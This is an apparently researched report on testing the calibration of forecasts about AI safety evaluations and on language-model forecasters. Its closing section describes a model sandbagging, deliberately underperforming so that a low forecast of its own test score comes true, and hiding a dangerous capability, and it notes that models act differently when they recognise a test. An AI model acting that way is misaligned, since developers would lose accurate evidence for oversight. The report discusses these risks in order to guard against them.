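A developer may run dozens of evaluations on each new model, but 36 results from one model are not independent, because they all depend partly on its general ability. If the model is stronger than a forecaster expected, her forecasts for hacking, virology and programming will probably all be too low. Epoch AI notes that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath are quite closely correlated with scores on the other three benchmarks in the survey, and suggests that a common capability factor may explain this. Official findings are also linked because the same committee makes them, often on the same day and with the same degree of caution.

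Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a model an 80% chance of crossing each of five thresholds. If the five results are independent, the chance that the model crosses none is about 1 in 3,000. If they all depend on one underlying ability, so that the model crosses either all five or none, the chance is 20%. In that second case, an observer who assumes independence and sees the model cross none will wrongly conclude that the forecaster is poorly calibrated.

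Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If each model contributes m results and any two results for the same model have correlation r, then n results are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With four results from each of nine models and a correlation of 0.5 (again invented), 36 results are worth 36/2.5, or about 14. To get the equivalent of 36, the observer would need 90 results from about 23 models. Metaculus deals with the problem in one of its tournaments by giving some questions a weight below 1 when their answers may be correlated.

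Adding more forecasters doesn't solve this problem, because their forecasts are all checked against the same few results. Respondents to the survey could give an 80% range for each quantity. For the five test scores, they gave 684 usable ranges, and about 81% of these contained the result. That is close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters, but a different score on any one of the five tests could have changed whether dozens of ranges contained the result. The share was 70% for Cybench and 87% for SWE-bench Verified. For the revenue of the three AI companies, a less technical question, it was 58%. Only about four in ten of the people who answered each question about test scores gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones.

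### Pooling other kinds of question

One way to get more outcomes is to count a forecaster's predictions about other things. If she has made 500 forecasts about elections, prices and product launches, an observer can properly test her calibration on those subjects, but it may not carry over to safety evaluations.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, for predictions of when AI will match humans at most work. They argue that people may be well calibrated on short, precisely worded questions and poorly calibrated on long-range, vague ones, and that calibration in one field doesn't guarantee it in another. Their predictions are harder to check than forecasts of safety evaluations, because no such AI has arrived and no forecast has come due, while evaluation results arrive every few months.

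Some experimental evidence suggests that calibration doesn't transfer well. Koriat and colleagues describe a training programme in which people answered 11 sets of 200 questions and learned after each set how well calibrated they had been. Almost all their improvement came immediately after the first set, and it didn't carry over to questions with different content, even though people answered in the same form. Perhaps they had learned only to lower their numbers by a certain amount on that kind of question.

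Pooling can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of 100 statements. Of the 50 about test scores, 30 turn out to be true, and of the 50 about official findings, 40 do. Her pooled record matches her forecasts exactly, but she is overconfident by ten percentage points about test scores and underconfident by ten about official findings, so a developer that relies on her for either will be misled.

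A forecaster's track record also depends on the mix of questions. About 70% of the questions on Metaculus' main feed resolve No, as did 80% of the yes-or-no questions in a tournament it held in the second quarter of 2025. A forecaster who learned there to lean towards predicting that nothing will happen may have an excellent record and still be slow to see that a fast-improving model is about to cross a threshold.

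The best questions to pool probably involve the same kind of decision, such as precautionary findings by several developers, but this again leaves the observer with few outcomes. A general forecasting record can help identify people who are badly calibrated everywhere, but a good record should earn only moderate trust in their forecasts of safety evaluations.

### Cooke's method: questions with known answers

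An organiser can test experts without waiting for results by asking them questions whose answers he knows and they don't. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, turned this into a method for weighting the experts on a panel. Each expert gives three values for every quantity: a low one that she thinks the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance. If she is well calibrated, 5% of the answers should fall below her low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

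The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This is a different measure from the calibration term in Murphy's split, and higher is better. The organiser multiplies the score by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, because very wide ranges are rarely wrong but give the panel little information. He can also give no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

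In an invented example, two experts, Anna and Ben, each give a range and a middle value for ten test questions. The true answer falls below Anna's range once, above it once, and inside it eight times, split evenly around her middle values. It falls below Ben's range three times, above it three times, and inside it four times. Cooke's formula gives Anna a calibration score of about 0.83 and Ben one of about 0.002. Even if Ben's ranges are scored as twice as informative as Anna's, she gets more than 99% of the combined weight.

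For AI evaluations, an organiser could test forecasters on scores that a developer or evaluator has measured but not yet published. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk, many experts seem not to have known how well existing models did on virology. Such a test would have revealed this before anyone relied on the dates they forecast.

However, the weights can depend on just a few answers. If two more answers had fallen outside Anna's ranges, one above and one below, her calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to about 0.10. The test questions also have to resemble the real one. Guessing an unpublished score for an existing model is good practice for guessing the next model's score, but may show little about how a safety committee will treat it. An organiser with only ten test questions would do better to use them to find people like Ben than to give one expert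 nearly all the weight.

### Getting more from each result

A yes-or-no answer discards information when the underlying result is a number. Suppose a forecaster's 80% range for a test score is 50–70%, and her errors follow a normal curve. A score of 90% would be almost four standard deviations above her expectation, which should happen less than once in 10,000 forecasts. That single result would show that something was badly wrong with her forecast. If she had instead forecast a 30% chance of passing, neither a pass nor a fail could show that on its own.

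Counting how many ranges contain the result is a poor way to score them. If a forecaster gives 0–100% for four test scores out of five and a very narrow range that misses the fifth, 80% of her ranges are right. Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score that also penalises width. For an 80% range, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better.

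The final Cybench score was 82%. A range of 50–70% is 20 points wide and misses by 12, so it scores 20 + 120 = 140. A range of 45–80% misses by only 2 and scores 35 + 20 = 55. A range of 30–95% contains the result but scores 65 because it is 65 points wide.

A forecaster can also give the whole probability curve instead of one range, and the curve can be graded with the continuous ranked probability score. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, defines this score as the Brier score for the forecast probability that the result will be above a threshold, added up over all possible thresholds. A developer that hasn't yet chosen its threshold can therefore use the same forecast and the same record.

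All those thresholds share one result, so they can't replace independent events. Parry and colleagues faced a similar problem when they ranked respondents' forecasts of the laboratory trial with novices. They used a score for quantile forecasts, which state values that the result has a given chance of falling below. But all 12 questions concerned the same trial, so anyone who overestimated novices would probably have been wrong on many of them. Scoring numbers more finely also doesn't help with a committee's finding, which is either yes or no.

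### Comparing people on the same questions

An average score reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as the forecaster's skill. Even a forecaster who knows that the true probability is p should expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 5%.

Judging forecasters by their average Brier score rewards them for avoiding hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster whose average is p(1 − p), with p below 50%, should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p. To protect an average of 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, she should skip every question between 20% and 80%, even if she knows each probability exactly. Many of the forecasts that would change a developer's decision are in that range.

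Gneiting and Raftery consider scores directly comparable only if they refer to the same set of situations. Metaculus' peer score follows this principle by comparing each person's logarithmic score on a question with everyone else's. The scores of all participants therefore add up to zero, and a question's difficulty doesn't itself put anyone at a disadvantage. With two forecasters, each one's score is 100 times the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. If the first forecaster said 60% and the second said 30%, the first gains 69 points if the answer is Yes and loses 56 if it is No.

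Comparing forecasters on the same questions takes fewer outcomes than testing their calibration, because both sides face the same luck. In the tournament mentioned above, ten professional forecasters and a team of ten forecasting programs answered 93 of the same questions. The programs' average head-to-head score was −20, with a 95% confidence interval from −28.6 to −11.4, so the people were clearly better. Metaculus had run similar comparisons in the three previous quarters, but with fewer than 100 questions a quarter, it couldn't tell from all four whether the gap was widening.

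When all forecasters make the same mistake, the one who makes it least gets an excellent relative score, but a developer can't tell from her rank whether events she gives a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. Prizes for finishing first also undermine honesty. Suppose 100 people all believe that a model has a 60% chance of crossing a threshold, and only the best forecast wins. If the others report 60%, someone who does the same will at best share the prize with them, while someone who reports 100% has a 60% chance of winning it alone. Asking many questions weakens this temptation without removing it. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) shows how hard it is to remove by design. A method that makes honesty the best strategy for people who think the others' forecasts are uninformative can still reward misreporting by people who think those forecasts contain information.

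### Tests that need no outcome

Some errors are visible before any result arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a developer will report a Critical model by June and a 30% chance that it will do so by December of the same year. Every report by June is also a report by December, so the second probability must be at least as high as the first.

A bookmaker could exploit her by selling her, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if the report comes by June, and buying from her, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if it comes by December. Both prices are fair according to her own probabilities. These trades put him $10 ahead. If the report comes by June, the two payouts cancel out and he keeps the $10. If it comes between July and December, she also owes him $100. If it hasn't come by the end of December, neither ticket pays and he keeps the $10. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees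 a loss a Dutch book, and they call probabilities that allow none "coherent".

Her incoherent probabilities worsen her score even if nobody bets. If she had said 35% for both dates, the sum of her two Brier scores would have been lower in every case: 0.845 instead of 0.85 if the report comes by June, 0.545 instead of 0.65 if it comes later in the year, and 0.245 instead of 0.25 if it doesn't come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general result by the philosopher James Joyce, that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever happens.

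An organiser can build coherence checks into a questionnaire by asking separately about High and Critical, or about whether a threshold will be crossed and whether a crossing will be published. These checks take little effort, but they catch only careless answers. A forecaster who gives 1% for June and 2% for December is coherent but may still be very wrong.

In another approach, reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides participants into groups and scores each person on how closely she predicts another group's forecasts. The organiser hopes that her best guess at what careful people will say matches what she would conclude after thinking carefully herself. This is attractive for questions that may never resolve, such as how much harm a model would do without safeguards that its developer does not intend to remove.

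*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people recruited online each made ten forecasts. Some got no reward for accuracy, some were rewarded using an ordinary proper score, and some were rewarded for correctly predicting what a separate group of superforecasters would say. The last group was significantly more accurate than the group with no reward. It was slightly less accurate than the proper-score group, but that difference could easily be due to chance. It also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as the proper-score group.

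This was an easier test of the method than real use would be. The superforecasters were a separate group with a record of accuracy, so predicting their forecasts was a good substitute for predicting the truth. In full reciprocal scoring, two groups predict each other, and neither necessarily has such a record. Even good forecasters can all make the same error. A participant who had perfectly predicted the superforecasters' typical date for the virology test would have earned the top reward despite missing the actual date by as much as they did.

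## Can language models make these forecasts?

A language model can answer hundreds of forecasting questions for less than an expert panel costs. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that one researched forecast from Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 24 cents in a test. On general questions about world events, the best systems built on language models now do about as well as skilled human forecasters. There is much less evidence on whether they can predict an AI system's test results.

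### From question to probability

Most language-model forecasters work in roughly this order:

1. The model reads the question and its resolution rules, writes search queries, and collects recent news and other pages.
2. It writes down reasons. Metaculus tells its own bots (programs that forecast automatically) to state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be No and one way it could be Yes.
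3. It gives a probability. The Metaculus prompt reminds it to put extra weight on the status quo.
4. The program repeats these steps several times, often with models from different companies.
5. It takes the mean or median of the answers, or has another model read all the reasoning and decide.
6. It may correct the result for a known bias.

The right correction depends on the bias. Some models give forecasts that are too close to 50%, and raising the odds to a power greater than 1 moves those forecasts further from 50%. Others give Yes too high a probability. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested five model combinations. Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. Multiplying the odds by 0.6 would lower a forecast of 40% to 29% and one of 60% to 47%.

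Much of this design comes from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose system came close to the accuracy of a human crowd. Since then the models have improved, and many now choose their next search after reading the results of the last one. Developers also train models on the outcomes of past questions. Afifi and colleagues trained a small model on 2,113 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, rewarding each forecast with one minus its Brier score. On 265 later questions, the model had a Brier score of 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 (lower is better). Both did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

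A model's written reasons can look more careful than they are. Afifi and colleagues print a record of their trained model forecasting whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. At each step the model had to list evidence for and against. Under "for" it put facts that made a meeting unlikely, such as Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran, and it listed nothing under "against" in its first four steps. It also searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign, which were long out of date. Its final forecast of 20% still scored well because no meeting took place.

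### Results against people and markets

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems had probably caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but the objection is fair, and the institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

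Metaculus offers a cleaner comparison because its professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same season. Two other tests compare AI systems with Polymarket prices on questions that have already resolved: FABench (Wang, Wang and Deng, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, 2026) and *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Questions | Result | Information |
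|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | 99 | Team of ten bots 1.25 points behind ten professionals (95% interval: 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead) | Bots could not see the professionals' forecasts |
| ForecastBench market questions, August 2026 | 57 for superforecasters, up to 3,076 for AI systems | Best AI system 76.6, superforecasters 75.6 (higher is better) | Both sides saw an earlier market price |
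| FABench | 54 | Six of eight models between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 above | Models had news and web pages up to 1 July 2026, but no market prices |
| Forecast-Dojo | 230 events, at several dates each | Best of 12 models 0.546, market 0.498 (lower is better) | Models had only a news archive; traders could use anything |

The scales differ, so scores are comparable only within a row. The Metaculus gap had been 20 points a year earlier. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was 0.26 points in the next tournament, although a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points. Averaging more forecasts evidently doesn't help if the extra forecasters are poor. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds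 of entrants, in September 2026.

The two market comparisons had different results, probably for several reasons. FABench used newer models that could search the web, and its 54 questions are too few to rule out chance as the cause of a small lead.

Few of these questions concern AI, let alone safety evaluations, but FABench's analysis of errors is still relevant. In one case, several models relied on a specific launch window from social media over a newer official statement, a mistake that would also hurt forecasts of what a developer will announce. Models may also struggle with the conditional questions that forecasters use to split a question into parts, such as how likely a model is to cross a threshold given a published result. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier.

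### Predicting machine-learning experiments

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a safety evaluation. They took eight small problems from past machine-learning contests, such as identifying dog breeds in photographs and predicting New York taxi fares. For each problem, they started from a working program with a middling score. Three language models then proposed and made changes to the program.

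Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it, though the harmful ones had to look sensible. This produced 288 changes, of which 269 were usable. Five models then predicted the score after each change. The models received the problem, the program, its current score, the proposal and the exact code edits, but not the result.

To compare problems with different scoring systems, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that problem. A change of +1 is an improvement about as large as the typical spread of those changes. In the table, R² measures how closely predictions and results follow a straight line, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect fit. The last column is R² divided by the value in the column before it.

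| Model | R² | Direction right | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The study has no human forecasters for comparison, but its figures give a rough baseline for predicting whether a change will raise or lower the score. About 67% of the changes meant to improve the score did so, and 19% of those meant to worsen it improved it instead. Someone who guessed that every change would have its intended effect would have been right about 74% of the time. Opus beat this baseline by eight percentage points, and the two weakest models fell below it. The predicting models weren't told the intended effects, though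 they could perhaps often guess them.

Bansal and colleagues correctly conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a score changed by 2, for example, Opus predicted a change of only about 1.2. But a well-calibrated forecaster with imperfect information would also underestimate large changes, because they are partly due to things nobody could have predicted. Someone using a prediction instead needs to know how much the score changed on average when the model predicted a change of 1. For Opus the average was 0.80, so its predictions were somewhat too large, and the other four models' predictions were even more so.

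With these figures, a forecaster can also turn a predicted score into a probability. Suppose Opus predicts an improvement of 0.5 (an invented figure). Multiplying by 0.80 corrects this to 0.4. With an R² of 0.49, results vary around the corrected prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.49), or 0.71. Zero is therefore 0.56 standard deviations below the corrected prediction. If results follow a normal distribution, the chance of an improvement is about 71%.

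The accuracy of the forecasts varied widely between problems. Opus's forecasts had an R² of 0.94 for spotting abusive comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. Some of this variation is noise, because each problem had only about 34 changes. But a model that predicts programming scores well may not predict virology scores well.

More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable and from 0.28 to 0.38 for Astra. Only Astra's gain was clearly larger than chance, though Opus's came close. Kimi and GLM hardly changed. Seeing the code edits also seemed to help the three strongest models, while a description of the data helped only Opus.

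Forecasting a safety evaluation is usually harder. These models knew exactly what would change, and each run took at most 15 minutes, whereas outsiders don't know how a developer has trained its next model. They can safely predict that its scores will rise, but the forecast depends on how much, which the models predicted least well. A developer's staff could supply more of this information. However, Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so chance variation in training may have made good predictions look worse than they were.

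### Do prompts that ask for reasons help?

Metaculus gives nearly all its own bots the same prompt, so its results compare models rather than prompts. The results suggest that longer reasoning helps. With the same prompt and news source, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.9 points with extended reasoning and 6.2 without it, and GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 at its high setting and 6.5 at its ordinary one. The margins of error overlap in both cases.

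Bosse and colleagues tested a stronger version of telling a model to think before answering. For each of 500 questions, a model wrote three to five sub-questions, then researched and forecast each one before Gemini 3 Pro gave the final probability. The Brier score improved from 0.141 without sub-questions to 0.132 with them, and using sub-questions gave a better score in 94.4% of repeated random samples of the questions.

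However, the whole gain came from calibration. The calibration term fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but the model became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Murphy's resolution term, which measures this ability and is better when higher, fell from 0.091 to 0.083. A simple correction based on past results might have achieved much the same gain without any sub-questions. The research on the sub-questions also took place two days later, when more news was available.

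Forecast-Dojo tested whether written notes improve models' forecasts. Each model forecast the same event on several dates, either from scratch or with a notebook containing its earlier assessment, evidence and open questions. The notebook improved the Brier score for six of the 12 models and worsened it for the other six. It cut the typical cost per forecast by 24% for the five proprietary models.

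Metaculus surveyed 39 people who build forecasting bots and concluded that, when everyone uses leading models, the set-up around the model makes a much larger difference than the instructions, though builders often believe their instructions matter a great deal. Builders who choose a good set-up may also be better at everything else, which could explain some of that difference. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 prize-winning builders for *Programming Prescience* and found that many had added complexity that didn't help and had tested their changes only piecemeal.

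Listing reasons had mixed effects in the human experiments, and the evidence that it helps models is no stronger. The evidence on models supports using a strong model, good searches and more reasoning before trying a more elaborate prompt.

### How a test can flatter a model

Researchers often test forecasters on events that have already happened, because waiting for new ones takes months. But the answers may then be in a model's training data. FABench avoids this by asking every question as of 1 July 2026, after the training data of every tested model ends. The researchers also ran the models without search. The best scored 55 on an index where always answering 50% scores 50, so the models probably hadn't memorized the outcomes. Newer models may have the answers in their training data, so a program writes new questions. The same problem affects tests that use past safety evaluations. For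 example, the training data of a model trained in 2026 probably includes the fact that OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, so asking the model to forecast that finding would test recall.

Search can also reveal the answer to a past question. An article from May, for example, might now have an August headline in its sidebar. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites such leaks as a reason to distrust claims that models beat superforecasters on past questions.

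Forecast-Dojo allows only archived news articles dated on or before the forecast date. FABench combines a news archive with live web pages, which a separate model checks for information from after the forecast date, without access to the question. That model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When it rechecked 3,087 pages with more reasoning, it found 14 that it had wrongly let through. At that rate, an agent that reads 20 pages has about a 9% chance of seeing at least one leak, though most leaks would be unrelated to its question. Reassuringly, the archive alone, which contains only pages saved before the forecast date, produced about four-fifths of the improvement from searching.

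Copying the market price is harder to call cheating, since a sensible forecaster would look at it, but it hides how much the model adds. ForecastBench shows a market price to its participants, including the superforecasters. *The Copier Line* (2026), by a pseudonymous analyst called Dominus, compared 527 sets of forecasts with that price and found that 442 were significantly worse and none was reliably better after allowing for the number of comparisons. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9.

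FABench, Forecast-Dojo and Afifi and colleagues all hide market prices from the models. Their results are the better guide for safety evaluations, because few evaluations have an active market whose price a model could copy.

### Writing enough questions to test calibration

Safety evaluations produce too few outcomes to test calibration well, and people write forecasting questions slowly. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch automated the job. Language models read news articles and company forecasts, proposed questions and added resolution rules. Other models then rejected any question that was ambiguous, poor or hard to resolve, which left 1,499 of the 14,073 drafts. Months later, three copies of a model looked up each answer, and a different model decided when they disagreed.

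An expert forecaster checked 100 of the resolved questions by hand. From his results, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions should have been void (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%), compared with about 8% on Metaculus. They also estimate that 4.9% of the automatic resolutions were wrong (1.6% to 9.8%). Other experts rated 149 questions. They accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting and rejected 8% as flawed.

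An error rate of this size matters little for forecasts near 50% but a lot for rare events. In the sample of 100, the system gave the opposite of the right answer to two questions. If it does this to 2% of all questions, events that happen 1% of the time will appear to happen about 3% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look much too confident that they won't happen. People should therefore check every Yes on a question about a rare danger, and a sample of the Noes.

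The system is also less suited to evaluation results because developers publish many of them in long safety reports, and Bosse and colleagues found that models have trouble extracting exact values from long PDF documents.

Results for the same model are correlated, and asking more questions doesn't solve that problem. As an invented example, if a program wrote 50 questions about each of 20 new models, and any two results for the same model had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers would carry only about as much information as 39 independent ones. That is still useful, and far more than anyone has collected by hand. Spreading the questions over more developers and models would help more than writing extra questions about each model.

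### Should a model forecast its own evaluation?

A developer could ask a model how it will do on a test, or how its successor will. The model may have useful information about its own abilities, and the developer can ask before any outsider has access. The model's forecasts about itself could also be too optimistic.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether models were too optimistic about their own ideas. Three of the five predicting models had also proposed the changes, so the researchers compared each model's predictions for its own ideas with the other models' predictions for the same ideas. On average, models rated their own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher than the other models did, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.08. This is good evidence against a large bias toward their own ideas. But the result may not apply to safety evaluations, because judging an idea for a taxi-fare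 program is different from judging one's own ability to plan a cyberattack.

Proposing an idea is also a kind of forecast. When asked for changes that would improve the score, Fable succeeded 88% of the time and Kimi 52%.

A bigger difficulty is that a model forecasting its own test score can also influence that score. If it forecasts a low score, it can make the forecast come true by doing badly, and its calibration will look excellent. Developers can't dismiss this possibility, because some models already behave differently when they recognise a test. A model forecasting its successor's score has less influence over the result, unless it also helps to train or test that successor.

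A developer that wants to try having a model forecast its own test results should give another company's model the same questions and information, and keep the forecasts out of the test itself. It can start with harmless tests and ask for a probability on each problem, which gives dozens of outcomes per test instead of one. If the model predicts its own results better than the outside model does, its forecasts deserve some weight. Even then, a high forecast for a dangerous capability should count for more than a low one, because a model hiding the capability would give a low forecast.
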